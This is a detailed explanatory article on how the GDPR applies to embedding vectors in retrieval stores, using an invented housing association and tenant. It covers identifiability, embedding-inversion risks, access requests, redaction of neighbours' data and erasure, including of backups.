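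HmbBfDI's argument starts from how a model handles text. In the paper's example, the name "Mia Müller" is split into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model works only with numbers that stand for them. It learns that "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. HmbBfDI regards this as information about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. It contrasts these fragments with the data in the CJEU's cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which single out or describe a person.

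HmbBfDI also discusses attacks that make models reproduce their training data. A model's output may contain a correct fact about someone by chance. To rule this out, an attacker has to compare the output with the training data, which are rarely public in full. This could take a disproportionate amount of skill, time and money, and *Breyer* excludes disproportionate means.

Five months later, in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that AI models are always anonymous. Responding to a request from the Irish regulator, it said that anonymity must be assessed case by case. As CNIL summarises the opinion, a model designed to produce or infer information about the people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify those people from its parameters or extract their data by querying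 it. An organisation therefore can't establish that a model is anonymous solely on the grounds that its parameters are abstract numbers.

*Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports on a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, for whom Bortnikov and Gosten work. The consultation drew 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. A sixth of respondents said that language models are always anonymous, a sixth said that they never are, and two thirds favoured a risk-based assessment. Bortnikov and Gosten say the view that models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

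### How an index differs from a model

Even if HmbBfDI is right about language models, its argument doesn't extend to retrieval stores. Its paper covers only the model and mentions RAG as one of the components around it. The paper's statements about "embeddings" are easy to misapply because the word has two meanings. Inside a language model, each token has a stored embedding vector, which is the same whichever text the token appears in. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-Legal, which has 128,256 token vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

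In a retrieval store, an embedding represents a whole passage. The vector for Keller's instalment letter is in the file only because she wrote it, and the vector would be different if she had owed a different amount. HmbBfDI's point that individual features disappear into general patterns doesn't apply, because a ready-made encoder processes each chunk separately.

A sentence recovered from a vector is also easier to check than one extracted from a language model. The attacker needs only the encoder, whereas confirming that a sentence extracted from a language model is genuine may require the training data.

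HmbBfDI rejects a comparison between embeddings and encryption because no key exists that would restore a model's training data in full. The comparison fits passage vectors better, though still imperfectly. An encoder and a trained inversion model can work almost like a key for a 32-token text, but they would probably recover only fragments of a 384-token chunk.

An organisation can also usually find and delete one vector without removing the others. In a language model, as Bortnikov and Gosten explain, the abstract representation of personal data in the weights prevents precise deletion, so a company that accepts that its model contains personal data may face requests it can't fulfil. A company with a vector index has less of this practical motive for wanting its data not to be personal, though the ability to delete a vector has no bearing on whether it is personal data.

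HmbBfDI's point about disproportionate effort still matters for vectors, but how much it matters depends on the encoder, the length of the chunks and what else the holder has. An organisation therefore has to assess each index and each holder separately.

### Classifying the association's vectors

The table applies the legal test to the housing association's file. The confidence levels are estimates of how likely a court is to agree.

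| Situation | Holder | Personal data? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors stored with their text | Association | Yes | Very high |
| Vectors linked to text by an identifier | Association | Yes | Very high |
| Vectors kept after deletion of the text | Association | Yes, with rare exceptions | High if names remain in the metadata, otherwise moderate |
| Vectors at a cloud host | Host, acting for the association | Yes | High |
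| Vectors alone | Independent analytics firm | Probably | Moderate |
| Vectors with added noise | Independent analytics firm | Probably | Moderate |
| Encrypted vectors | Independent holder without the key | Probably not | Fairly high |
| One average of many tenants' vectors | Independent analytics firm | Probably not | Moderate |

### When the association can look up the text

In the simplest arrangement, the text and metadata are stored with the vector, and a search for "mould" returns all three for Keller's chunk. The caseworker reads the text and sees Keller's name in the sender field. The association has linked the vector to Keller without reconstructing any text from it, so the success rate of inversion attacks is irrelevant.

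There is a good argument that the vector is personal data, like the text and the sender field beside it, rather than just a technical aid. HmbBfDI's own paper gives the example of a library card that shows only a number. The number is personal data for anyone with access to the library system that shows whose it is. The association can look up the person behind a vector in the same way. The vector's purpose, finding her letters, also links it to her.

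The Datenschutzkonferenz mentions two designs, one that stores the chunk with the vector and one that stores a link to text kept elsewhere. With a link, the association has to get an identifier from the index and then look up the letter in its document system. If it separates and protects the two systems properly, the vectors may count as pseudonymised, but they are still personal data for the association. This is true even if the staff who run the index have no access to the letters, because both systems belong to the same controller.

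Deleting the identifiers would not break the connection either. While the association still has the letters and the encoder, it can split and embed the letters again and match the new vectors to the old ones. This is a small job for 10,000 chunks, and each new vector should match the old vector for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences.

This conclusion does not cover vectors of texts that are not about any person, such as the bin collection notice, if the association can reliably separate them from the rest. However, separating them usually has little benefit for the association.

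### After the text has been deleted

If the association deletes Keller's letters from its document system but leaves her 14 vectors in the index, the status of those vectors depends first on their metadata. If the sender field still names Keller, a search for "mould" returns a vector labelled with her name, and the association learns that she probably wrote about mould. It can learn this without the letter or an inversion attack. BayLfD's reasoning about similarity search applies well here, because the search indicates the topic of a vector already labelled with her name.

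If the association also deletes the metadata, identification takes more work. But if it still uses the same encoder for searches, it can embed any remaining copy of the text and find the matching vectors. There may be copies in backups, email folders or a caseworker's notes, and Keller may enclose her own with a complaint. The association could also guess the wording of standard letters or try to reconstruct short messages from their vectors.

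The vectors could be anonymous if no copies or labels remain, every chunk is a long piece of original prose, and the association used a private encoder that it has since destroyed. Few organisations will meet all these conditions without planning to. The association should therefore assume that leftover vectors are personal data unless it has evidence to the contrary. This conclusion is only moderately certain when the metadata contains no names, because no court has ruled on such a case and recovering text from long chunks still works poorly.

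### At the cloud host

Since the EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective, the vectors are personal data at the cloud host too, even if the host has no text. Encrypting them before upload improves security but doesn't change their status, because the association has the key.

An organisation doesn't stop being the controller of a retrieval system because someone else built or runs it. For example, the EDPS, an EU regulator, names itself as the controller for its staff's use of language models through GPT@EC, a European Commission service, including its RAG function (EDPS, 2026).

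This result is uncertain mainly because the EDPB's rule on processors comes from draft guidelines. It could also change if the host started using the vectors for its own purposes, such as improving its search product. The host would then be a controller for that use, and the result would depend on what the host itself could find out, as it does for the analytics firm.

### At the analytics firm

The firm's copy is the hardest to classify because neither BayLfD's reasoning nor the association's ability to look up the text settles its status. The table lists the facts that matter most.

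| Fact | Points towards personal data | Points towards anonymous data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A public model that the firm can identify and query | A private model to which the firm has no access |
| Chunks | Short messages, forms and published texts | Long passages of original prose |
| Identifying details | Present in the text when the association embedded it | Removed before embedding |
| Other information | A tenant list or copies of letters within the firm's reach | No realistic way to get either |
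| Size of the file | Very large, which helps some attacks when the encoder is unknown | Small |
| Later recipients | A likely transfer to a company that can recover text | No likely transfer, and deletion after the analysis |

If the association used a popular encoder, its file has several of the features in the middle column. Some chunks are short emails or standard letters, and some contain names. The firm could test which encoder produced the vectors, invert the shortest texts and guess what fills the blanks in the standard letters. These methods would fail on most of the file, but one reliable identification is enough to bring the whole file within the GDPR.

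The vectors are probably personal data for the firm. The firm only wants to count complaints about damp, and to identify anyone it would have to take considerable extra steps and possibly break a contract. That makes identification less likely in practice, but the EDPB gives limited weight to a lack of motive and to contractual promises. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because the published attacks used other texts and encoders, and a test on the association's own file could change it.

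The association could reduce the risk of identification before sharing the file. Removing names, addresses and reference numbers before embedding is more reliable than hiding them afterwards, because no attack can recover a name from a vector if the encoder never received it. At most, an attacker could guess the name from other details, although a letter about a rare illness and a fire in a particular building could still identify its writer. The association could also leave out short chunks and forms. If it trained its own encoder and kept it private as well, the argument for anonymity would be strong.

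### Noise, encryption and averages

As long as the association keeps the original vectors, the altered ones are not anonymous to it, because it can match each slightly altered vector to the closest original. The alteration matters mainly for an independent recipient.

Noise can sharply reduce exact reconstruction while leaving candidate matching almost untouched. Suppose the association adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 768 numbers in a vector of length 1. The noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The similarity between the original and the noisy vector is then about

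1 / √(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 0.96.

A correct guess at Keller's instalment letter would score about 0.96 instead of 1.00. The guess with the wrong amount, which scored 0.97 earlier, would score about 0.93. The gap hardly shrinks, and random variation would typically change it by only about 0.002. The firm could still pick out the correct guess, and if it knew the noise level, it would also know what score to expect from a true match. So a noisy file that is still good for search is probably still personal data if it contains forms or other guessable texts.

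A strongly encrypted file, by contrast, is probably anonymous to a thief or an independent recipient who has no realistic way to get the key, because the file is of no practical use without it.

Averaging can work if the group is large, but not if the average describes one person. The average of Keller's 14 vectors is a summary of her letters, so it relates to her as much as the separate vectors do. Averages over very small groups are also risky. In the earlier example, Keller's chunk about mould had the vector **a** = (2, 1, 2) and a neighbour's chunk about parking had **b** = (2, 2, −1). Their average is **m** = (2, 1.5, 0.5). The neighbour has a copy of the parking letter and can embed it to get **b**, then calculate

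2**m** − **b** = (4, 3, 1) − (2, 2, −1) = (2, 1, 2),

which is exactly Keller's vector. Publishing a new average after each letter would cause the same problem in a group of any size. If **m**₁₀₀ is the average of the first 100 vectors and **m**₁₀₁ includes one more, the new vector is 101**m**₁₀₁ − 100**m**₁₀₀.

A single average of the vectors from thousands of tenants' letters is much less likely to be personal data than a file with a separate vector for every passage. It more closely resembles a statistical report containing only conclusions and aggregated data, which HmbBfDI notes the Danish regulator does not consider personal data. Confidence in this is only moderate, because someone who has the other vectors could subtract them and recover an individual one.

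### The record to keep

If the association accepts that an index contains personal data, its record of the classification can be short. The record should state what each entry contains, where the text is, who hosts the index, who receives copies and which legal basis covers the embedding. The association can already look up its own letters, so it doesn't need to pay for inversion tests to classify the index, although it may want those tests for a security assessment.

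A claim that vectors are anonymous needs much more evidence. CNIL's list of documents for AI models is a useful template, even though it wasn't written for embeddings. Adapted to a vector file, the record would contain:

- the encoder and its version, who can query it, and any changes made to the vectors
- the kinds of text in the file, the spread of chunk lengths, and the names and other details removed before embedding
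- each holder's role, what other information it has or could get, and who might receive the file next
- the attacks tested, their settings and costs, and how many people they identified, not just average scores
- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and the advice of the data protection officer
- the remaining risks, the conclusion for each holder, its date and the person responsible for it

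CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. For the association, the easiest test is to embed a few standard letters, filled in with likely names and amounts, and look for matches in the index. Next it could try to invert the shortest chunks, then the longer ones. It has the original letters, so it can tell which results are correct. It should also record whether an outsider without the letters could have identified them.

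Once an attack succeeds, the association could treat the whole file as personal data, or keep testing to see which chunks it could safely share. CNIL describes a similar choice for a hospital that trains a language model first on public data and then on medical reports. If simple queries extract some of the public data, the hospital can stop testing and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or continue testing to find out how exposed they are.

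A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as CNIL points out, resistance to one technique doesn't show resistance to another. For example, a test with Vec2Text alone shows little about whether an attacker could guess the blanks in a form. CNIL recommends that a provider who claims a system falls outside the GDPR give its users enough documentation to check the claim. The association should give the analytics firm the same kind of documentation, since the firm has to reach its own conclusion about the file.

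### When to reassess

CNIL recommends regular checks that take account of new attack techniques. Once a year seems a sensible minimum for vectors, and some events should prompt a new assessment straight away:

- a new attack that works on the encoder, needs fewer examples or copes with longer chunks
- a new encoder, shorter chunks or a new kind of document, such as eviction files
- the publication or theft of a private encoder
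- a new recipient, or a merger that gives an existing one a tenant list
- a leak of letters, identifiers, keys or vectors
- deletion of the text while the vectors remain
- a relevant court ruling, a final version of the EDPB's guidelines or a change to the GDPR

The association can reassess the vectors later, but it can't recall a file it has already sent out. It therefore needs to consider foreseeable improvements in attacks before it shares the vectors, particularly if the recipient plans to keep them for years.

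If someone identifies a tenant from vectors that the association had called anonymous, the association can sensibly follow CNIL's advice for models. It should stop anyone from exploiting the weakness, find out whether anyone already has, and decide whether there has been a data breach. It must document any breach and notify the regulator within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also inform the tenants.

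In CNIL's view, a provider may escape liability for a breach if its analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible, and the provider responded properly. That defence would be difficult for an organisation that shares vectors of short, named messages today, because researchers have published ways to recover words from embeddings since at least 2020.

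## Answering an access request

Suppose Maria Keller emails the housing association on 5 March and asks what data it holds about her. She doesn't have to mention the GDPR or give a reason. The association must answer free of charge by the end of 5 April. It can take up to two months longer if the request is complex, but it must tell her why by the original deadline.

The association has to confirm that it processes Keller's data, give her a copy and explain the purposes, the categories of data, the recipients, the storage period, the source of anything she did not supply, her other rights and any automated decisions about her. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) call for an explanation tailored to the person, so a link to the privacy notice will rarely be enough. The association should tell Keller that it embeds tenants' letters so that caseworkers can search them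 by meaning. It should also name the cloud host and the analytics firm instead of writing "service providers". In a report on how controllers handle access requests, the EDPB (2025) found that awareness of the guidelines was limited and that some controllers did not follow parts of them.

### What counts as a copy

In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes in which officials had assessed their cases. The CJEU held, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that the applicants were entitled to all the personal data in the notes but not necessarily to the notes themselves. A full summary of the data was enough if it was intelligible, meaning that the applicants could see what the data were and check that they were accurate and lawfully processed.

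Unlike the directive, the GDPR expressly requires a copy. In the CJEU case *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a man had asked the credit agency CRIF for emails and database extracts containing his data, and CRIF had sent him a summary list. The court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully, so a general description is not enough. The copy must also be intelligible, according to the CJEU's press release, *GDPR* (2023). The ruling, quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, entitles people to extracts from documents or databases, or to whole documents, only if these are essential for exercising their rights effectively. Even then, the controller must take other people's rights into account.

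The EDPB adopted its guidelines about five weeks before that judgment, but they are consistent with it. In paragraph 152, the EDPB explains that the word "summary" in *YS* does not let a controller leave anything out. The association can compile Keller's data in one file instead of sending every original, as long as the file is complete and does not alter the content.

It could therefore send each of her letters once, rather than nine overlapping chunks, and explain that the store holds passages from them. But it should first compare the chunks with the letters. If its software misread €1,240 as €1,740 in a scanned letter, caseworkers and the chatbot have been using the wrong figure. Keller needs to see that figure to have it corrected, and the EDPB expects controllers to disclose the data they hold, even if inaccurate.

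### Whether the copy includes the numbers

The text and metadata clearly belong in the copy. It is less clear whether the association must also hand over the 14 vectors, which contain 10,752 numbers in total.

The argument for always including vectors starts from Article 15(3), which covers "personal data undergoing processing". Storing vectors and comparing them with queries is processing. In *F.F.*, the CJEU held that personal data includes information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness, and the EDPB lists derived, inferred and pseudonymised data among the data to disclose. The EDPB also rejects complexity as a reason to omit data. In its Example 27, an online shop has to hand over coded activity records and explain the codes. Keller's vectors would fit in a file of about 43 KB, so providing them would be trivial.

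The opposing argument is that the text already gives Keller the same information in readable form. The shop can explain that "B" means a completed purchase, but nobody can explain what the 300th number in a vector means. In a footnote to the same example, the EDPB excludes the lowest level of raw data that only machines can read, such as bits. The association's computers also store Keller's letters as bytes, and perhaps as token codes, but few people would expect a separate copy of each.

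That footnote supports the argument only by analogy, because a vector is the product of an analysis rather than the lowest level of raw data. *YS* also offers limited support. In that case, the CJEU held that the officials' legal analysis was not in itself personal data, partly because the applicants could not check its accuracy, but a vector can be checked by embedding the text again and comparing the results. In *F.F.*, the court also took a broad view of information that results from processing. The argument is stronger as one about the form of the copy than as one about whether vectors are personal data.

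It also depends on the association still having the text. If it has deleted the letters but kept the vectors, only the vectors convey the information, so it should send Keller the numbers with any remaining metadata, the encoder's name and version, and an explanation of what the vectors are for. Keller could then embed her own copy of a letter and see whether the vectors match. Telling her only that the association holds "some embeddings" would be the kind of general description that *F.F.* rejects. The association should not run an inversion attack and send her the result as a copy, because the reconstruction might contain invented details.

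The controller also cannot delete the leftover vectors and then reply that it holds nothing. In the EDPB's Example 6, a company handling an access request discovers that it has kept a job application for too long. It has to give access first and then delete the application.

No authority appears to have ruled on whether the numbers belong in the copy. The EDPB's guidelines do not mention embeddings, and the Datenschutzkonferenz confirms that access rights can reach the vector database but does not specify the form of the answer. *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), an index of 13 guidance papers on AI compiled by the German state regulator LfDI Baden-Württemberg, shows that several of them, including the EDPB's opinion on AI models, do not cover access.

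The EDPB's broad view of what to disclose supports including the vectors, while the CJEU's emphasis on intelligibility supports treating the text as enough. The most defensible reading, held with only moderate confidence, is that the text is normally enough but the vectors must be provided if the text is no longer held. The association can avoid most of the dispute by sending the text, stating that it also holds an embedding of each passage, and offering the vectors in a separate file.

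### Finding the 14 chunks

Under paragraph 125 of the guidelines, a controller has to search all its IT systems, and those of its processors, using details likely to produce matches given how the information is structured. It also has to search records about other people that are likely to contain the requester's data. The table shows an invented sequence of searches that finds all of Keller's chunks.

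| Search | New chunks | Running total | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender field in the metadata | 9 | 9 | Letters by other people, or saved without a sender |
| Exact text "Keller" | 2 | 11 | Misspellings, descriptions and pronouns |
| Variants of her name | 1 | 12 | Passages that do not name her |
| Remaining chunks of each letter found | 1 | 13 | Letters that no earlier search found |
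| Similarity search for parking complaints | 1 | 14 | Subjects that nobody thinks to search for |

Searching the sender field finds all nine chunks from Keller's own letters. The exact text search adds two chunks from neighbours but also returns unrelated passages. Other tenants may be called Keller, and *Keller* is the German word for "cellar", so the search would also return German letters that mention a cellar. Searching for her tenancy number or telephone number would produce fewer false matches but would find only letters that quote it.

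Useful variants of the name include "Kellar", "M. K.", a former surname and "Ke11er", which scanning software might produce by misreading the letter l as the number 1. The next chunk of one neighbour's letter begins "She does this every weekend", and only the rest of the letter shows who "she" is. The association should therefore check every chunk that shares a document identifier with one it has already found.

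The last chunk contains the sentence "The woman upstairs has blocked the entrance with her car again." It relates to Keller because the association knows who lives above the sender. A caseworker could find it by embedding a phrase such as "tenant parks in front of the entrance" and reading the closest results.

Similarity search is unreliable on its own. Two tenants' complaints about mould may be closer to each other than to anything else either tenant wrote, so a query for "Keller" can return the wrong person's letters. The search also returns the *k* closest chunks even if none of them concerns Keller, and a chunk that does may rank just below them. A vector index that skips part of the store can miss even a close match.

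The guidelines do not say whether a controller has to search by meaning. But the EDPB ties the search to how the information is structured, and the association built this store to search by meaning. It would struggle to argue that doing so for Keller is too burdensome, especially as the EDPB recognises no general exemption for requests that take a lot of effort. The EDPB also warns that powerful search functions can threaten privacy. Each similarity search shows a caseworker other tenants' letters, so the association should limit who runs these searches and which subjects they cover.

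The reply should reflect the data as they were when the request arrived. The association would do well to export the 14 entries as soon as it finds them, before a routine update splits the letters differently. If the association knows that a recently deleted letter remains in a backup, the EDPB expects it to tell Keller and, where technically feasible, to give her access to that letter too.

### Protecting the neighbours

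Keller's right of access covers the five chunks from neighbours' letters even though they are also the neighbours' personal data. But under Article 15(4), her copy must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB expects the association to establish first that disclosure would really affect a neighbour, and a general worry about upsetting neighbours is not enough. The association is then expected to look for a way to protect both sides, and to decide whose right prevails only if it finds none.

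Usually the association can black out part of the text. If a chunk begins "I, Petra Lang, have asked Ms Keller twice to move her car," the association could remove Lang's name and leave the rest. Keller might still guess who wrote it, and if the letter described threats, the association might have to withhold more. It has to explain any refusal within a month and tell Keller that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

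Giving Keller the vector could undo the redaction, because the association embedded the sentence with Lang's name in it. If Keller can use the same encoder, she can recover the name by candidate matching, since she has only a few neighbours' names to try. The association therefore has a specific reason under Article 15(4) to withhold the vectors of redacted chunks. Embedding the redacted text would protect Lang, but the new vector would not be a copy of anything in the store.

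Keller is also entitled to any available information about where the association got data that she did not supply, and the EDPB considers that Article 15(4) does not apply to this part of the answer. Taken literally, this means the association would have to black out Lang's name in the copy and then name her as the source. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. National law can restrict access under Article 23 of the GDPR, so the association should check for such a rule before it names anyone. Writing "a neighbour" would be the cautious choice, but Keller could challenge it if no legal restriction applies.

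### Labels and search logs

If the association's software has marked Keller as a "frequent complainer" or given her a risk score for rent arrears, the copy has to include that label or score, and the association should explain what it means. The association doesn't have to recreate similarity scores that the software calculated for a single search and then discarded, because the right covers only data the association still has.

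When a caseworker searches for "Keller mould bedroom", the system may log those words, the time and the caseworker's name, and the chatbot may save its answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz applies access rights to prompts and outputs too, so Keller's copy should include logged questions and saved answers about her. A text search of the logs has the same gaps as a text search of the letters, and would miss a query such as "flat 12 arrears".

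The EDPB's guidelines left open how far access extends to records of who has viewed a file, because *Pankki S* was pending before the CJEU. In June 2023, the court held that people can find out when and why staff consulted their data, but not which employees did so unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively. The association should therefore give Keller the dates and purposes of the searches and usually leave out the caseworkers' names.

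### When the controller cannot find the person

Some controllers have no need to know whose data they hold. Article 11 does not require them to keep or collect identifying information just to answer requests. If such a controller can show that it cannot identify the person, it may refuse access, and it must tell the person so if possible.

The association can't rely on Article 11 for chunks that it can trace to Keller, but it might be able to rely on it for old vectors that have lost both their text and their metadata. The analytics firm has a better case, since it can count complaints about damp without knowing who made them. Even if the vectors are personal data for the firm, it does not have to run an attack on its own file to find Keller.

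The controller can no longer use this excuse if she supplies the missing information, which it should not refuse to accept. In the EDPB's Example 10, someone asks for footage from a building's security cameras. The operator does not have to identify everyone it films, but it can probably find the footage if the person gives a day and time.

Keller could similarly send the firm copies of her letters. To find the matching vectors, the firm would need the association's encoder and would have to split the letters the way the association did. If the association had given her the vectors, she could send those instead, and the firm could find them in its file within seconds without the encoder.

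There is a good argument for giving Keller her vectors even while the text exists. Under *F.F.*, she can have a database extract if it is essential for exercising her rights, and the firm may be able to find her data only through her vectors. The argument is weaker if the association can point the firm to the right entries another way, such as by their position in the file.

A match shows which vectors come from Keller's letters, but not that Keller sent the request. A neighbour with a copy of one of her letters could make the same request to learn whether the firm holds it. The firm has to confirm who is asking, and the EDPB considers a copy of an identity card generally inappropriate for this. Instead, the association could send a one-time code to the email address it already has for Keller, and she could pass it on to the firm. The firm should also accept only exact matches, because tenants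 share standard letters. Its reply would have to include any label it attached to her vectors and the name of anyone it passed them to.

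## When erasure is owed, and what counts as erasure

Suppose Keller has moved out, and on 1 September she asks the association to delete everything it holds about her. Article 17 entitles her to erasure only where one of six grounds applies and none of five exceptions does. The association has to check this for each letter, and the answer can be different for the letter's vectors.

### Grounds and exceptions

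The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report on how organisations handle such requests, sets out both lists. A controller has to erase personal data if:

- it no longer needs them for the purpose for which it collected or used them
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis
- the person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing
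- the controller has processed them unlawfully
- EU or national law requires their erasure
- it collected them from a child, on the basis of consent, in connection with an online service

The controller can refuse to the extent that it needs the data:

- for freedom of expression and information
- to comply with a legal obligation or carry out a public task
- for reasons of public health
- for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it
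- to establish, exercise or defend legal claims

The words "to the extent" matter for a retrieval store because a law that makes the association keep a letter for several years does not require caseworkers to be able to search it by meaning. The table applies this to Keller's 14 chunks, using invented facts.

| Text | Chunks | Reason to keep it | What happens to the text | What happens to the vectors |
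|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about mould | 4 | Keller is claiming compensation | Kept until the claim ends | Kept only if staff need them for the claim |
| Instalment letter | 1 | Tax law | Moved to a restricted archive | Deleted |
| Old repair requests | 4 | None | Deleted | Deleted |
| Neighbours' complaints about her parking | 5 | None, now that she has moved | Deleted, or stripped of her details | Deleted, with any remaining text embedded again |

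Moving a letter to a restricted archive has some official support. In the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), the German regulators list two good practices for records that a controller must keep by law: withdrawing access rights to them and marking them. If the association removes Keller's details from a neighbour's letter and keeps the rest, it has to replace the old vector with an embedding of the edited letter, because the old one could still reveal her name.

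Controllers often refuse erasure requests for reasons that Article 17 doesn't recognise. Almost all the Bulgarian respondents that had received requests and described their practice relied on legitimate interest to refuse them or to keep using the data. Legitimate interest is a legal basis for processing, but not one of the five exceptions. Some of the six online casinos that the Danish regulator questioned said that if a customer withdrew consent, they would look for a new legal basis instead of deleting the data. The regulator attributed this to confusion about what a legal basis is.

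A controller also cannot refuse erasure on a vague belief that some law requires retention. Malta's regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quote, because no law required the insurer to keep that data.

### Erasure without a request

Article 17(1) gives Keller a right to erasure and separately obliges the controller to erase the data when a ground applies, even if she doesn't ask. Finland's regulator fined a parking enforcement company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed. A court reduced the fine to €70,000.

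The end of a retention period therefore usually creates the same duty as a request. Some controllers struggle to set those periods, and one respondent applied the longest period for any of its activities to all of them. The association would make the same mistake if it kept its whole index for as long as tax law requires it to keep payment letters.

A controller also cannot keep data just because the system that holds them still exists. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) concern shared databases designed to make any later change to an entry detectable. Even for these, the guidelines reject the assumption that the lifetime of the database is an appropriate retention period. The case for keeping data that long is much weaker for an ordinary vector index, which its operator can change at will.

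An objection can also trigger the duty to erase. If the association relies on legitimate interests to embed letters, a tenant can object under Article 21 for reasons arising from her situation. Keller might explain that her letters describe her son's illness and that she doesn't want them to come up whenever a caseworker searches for asthma. The association would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds that outweighed hers. If she succeeded, it would have to delete the vectors, even if she never used the word "erase". It could keep the letters as long as it needed them to manage her tenancy.

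Whether a person can obtain erasure by objecting depends on the legal basis for the processing. A tenant has no general right to object to processing that the association needs for the tenancy contract, though it would be hard to argue that the contract requires search by meaning. The German regulators found that some controllers confuse objection with withdrawal of consent, for instance by referring to withdrawal when the legal basis is a contract.

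### Whether an index can outlive its text

Once the association has deleted Keller's old repair requests, the four vectors made from them are no longer needed for retrieving those requests. If the vectors are still personal data, the first ground for erasure in Article 17 applies to them.

Studying complaints over many years would be a different purpose, which would have to be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis. The association would also have to show that it needs separate vectors for the study. That would be difficult, because it could count the complaints about damp before deleting anything and keep only the totals. For the same reason, it could hardly claim that erasing the vectors would seriously impair its statistics.

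The association can therefore lawfully keep an index after deleting its text only if the vectors are anonymous even to the association itself, which is rare, or if they serve a separate lawful purpose that totals could not serve. An index that remains only because nobody connected it to the deletion process meets neither condition.

The EDPB describes similar oversights in older systems. Some controllers thought they had met an erasure request by letting the customer delete an account or an app, although the customer's data stayed in their internal systems. One assumed that the right to erasure did not cover personal data in emails. The EDPB recommends mapping where personal data are stored. The association's map has to include the vector index, its keyword index and every copy of either.

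### Deadlines and recipients

The association has to erase the data without undue delay and tell Keller what it has done by the end of 1 October. The rules on extensions and refusals are the same as for access requests.

Deleting 14 vectors will rarely justify an extension. The Czech regulator surveyed 20 medium-sized and large companies, mainly online retailers, and found that they took a week on average to comply fully with a request and three or four weeks in difficult cases. If Keller asks for a copy and for erasure in the same letter, the association should answer the access request first. After that, the Czech regulator recommends asking the person to confirm that they still want the data erased.

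Under Article 19, the association also has to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has to name those recipients to Keller if she asks. The cloud host acts on the association's instructions, so the association can order the host to delete its copies.

The analytics firm is a harder case because, if the vectors are anonymous for the firm, it is debatable whether it ever received personal data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU answered a similar question from the controller's perspective, but that ruling concerned the duty to inform people when collecting their data. Its reasoning applies fairly well to Article 19, which also places its duty on the controller, so the association should notify the firm.

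Even with a notice, the firm's obligations depend on whether the vectors are personal data for it. If they are, the firm is a controller and must apply Article 17 itself. If they are anonymous for the firm, only a contract can oblige it to delete them, so the association should agree on deletion with the firm before sharing the file.

The firm may also learn from the notice which vectors concern the same person. If it is told to delete entries 212, 3,045 and twelve others, it can infer that those 14 vectors probably concern one person. The association could avoid this by combining several tenants' deletions in one notice, as long as that doesn't cause undue delay, or by sending a new file and requiring the firm to destroy the old one.

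### What regulators found in practice

The EDPB's report summarises a year of checks by 32 regulators. Nine of them opened or continued formal investigations, and 23 only gathered facts, according to the EDPB's announcement of 18 February 2026. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average. Most of the 764 controllers that responded had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

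Practice is probably worse than these results suggest. Most of the answers were controllers' descriptions of their own procedures. The response was also low among the 7,943 controllers the regulators contacted. The report mentions fear of an investigation and the lack of any procedure for erasure requests among the possible reasons, so controllers with poor erasure practices may have been less likely to reply.

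The report identifies seven recurring problems. It doesn't discuss vector indices, but its findings on backups and on weak anonymisation apply to them directly.

### Backups

A backup made in August still contains all 14 of Keller's vectors after the association deletes them from the live index in September. The right to erasure also covers that copy. Many controllers excluded backups by default without justifying the exclusion, and half of the regulators that responded raised concerns about how controllers handle backups.

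The duty to erase personal data can conflict with the duty to keep it secure, because backups protect the data, for example against ransomware, and editing a backup can damage it. The EDPB accepts that changing or deleting individual records in a backup may not always be advisable. But a controller that leaves them there should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, when it restores the system.

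Many controllers did neither. Some in Germany never removed personal data from backups and had no process to stop deleted data from returning when they restored a backup. In the Czech Republic, most respondents said they also deleted data from backups, but some meant only that a newer backup would eventually overwrite the old one. The Czech regulator doubted whether the answers were consistent.

How long a controller may wait for that overwriting is unsettled. One regulator found that some controllers deleted data in stages over long periods, and it had difficulty concluding that they had done so "without undue delay". The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what the phrase means for backups. A backup with no end date would be very hard to defend. Until there is guidance, the safest reading is that a controller may let a backup expire if the period is short and fixed, nobody uses the backup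 for anything except recovery, and the controller repeats the deletions after every restoration.

Some controllers avoid the wait by replacing the personal data in a backup with random characters, which the EDPB lists among its best practices. The equivalent for an index would be to overwrite Keller's vectors, and the text and metadata stored beside them, with random values.

Deleted vectors can also be recreated from the source text. If the association restores an old copy of its document system and embeds everything again, Keller's vectors will come back, even if it has deleted them from every backup of the index. Its record of deletions therefore also has to cover the source documents.

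### Weak anonymisation in place of deletion

Many controllers in the survey anonymised data instead of deleting it, often so they could still use it for statistics. More than a third of the Czech respondents used both methods, depending on the system. They said anonymisation was technically simpler than deletion, and in some systems it was apparently the only way to keep the remaining records consistent.

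Some controllers only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which the EDPB says does not fulfil the GDPR's deletion requirements. Larger controllers did not always use better methods, as some relied on weak masking while some medium-sized controllers used strong methods.

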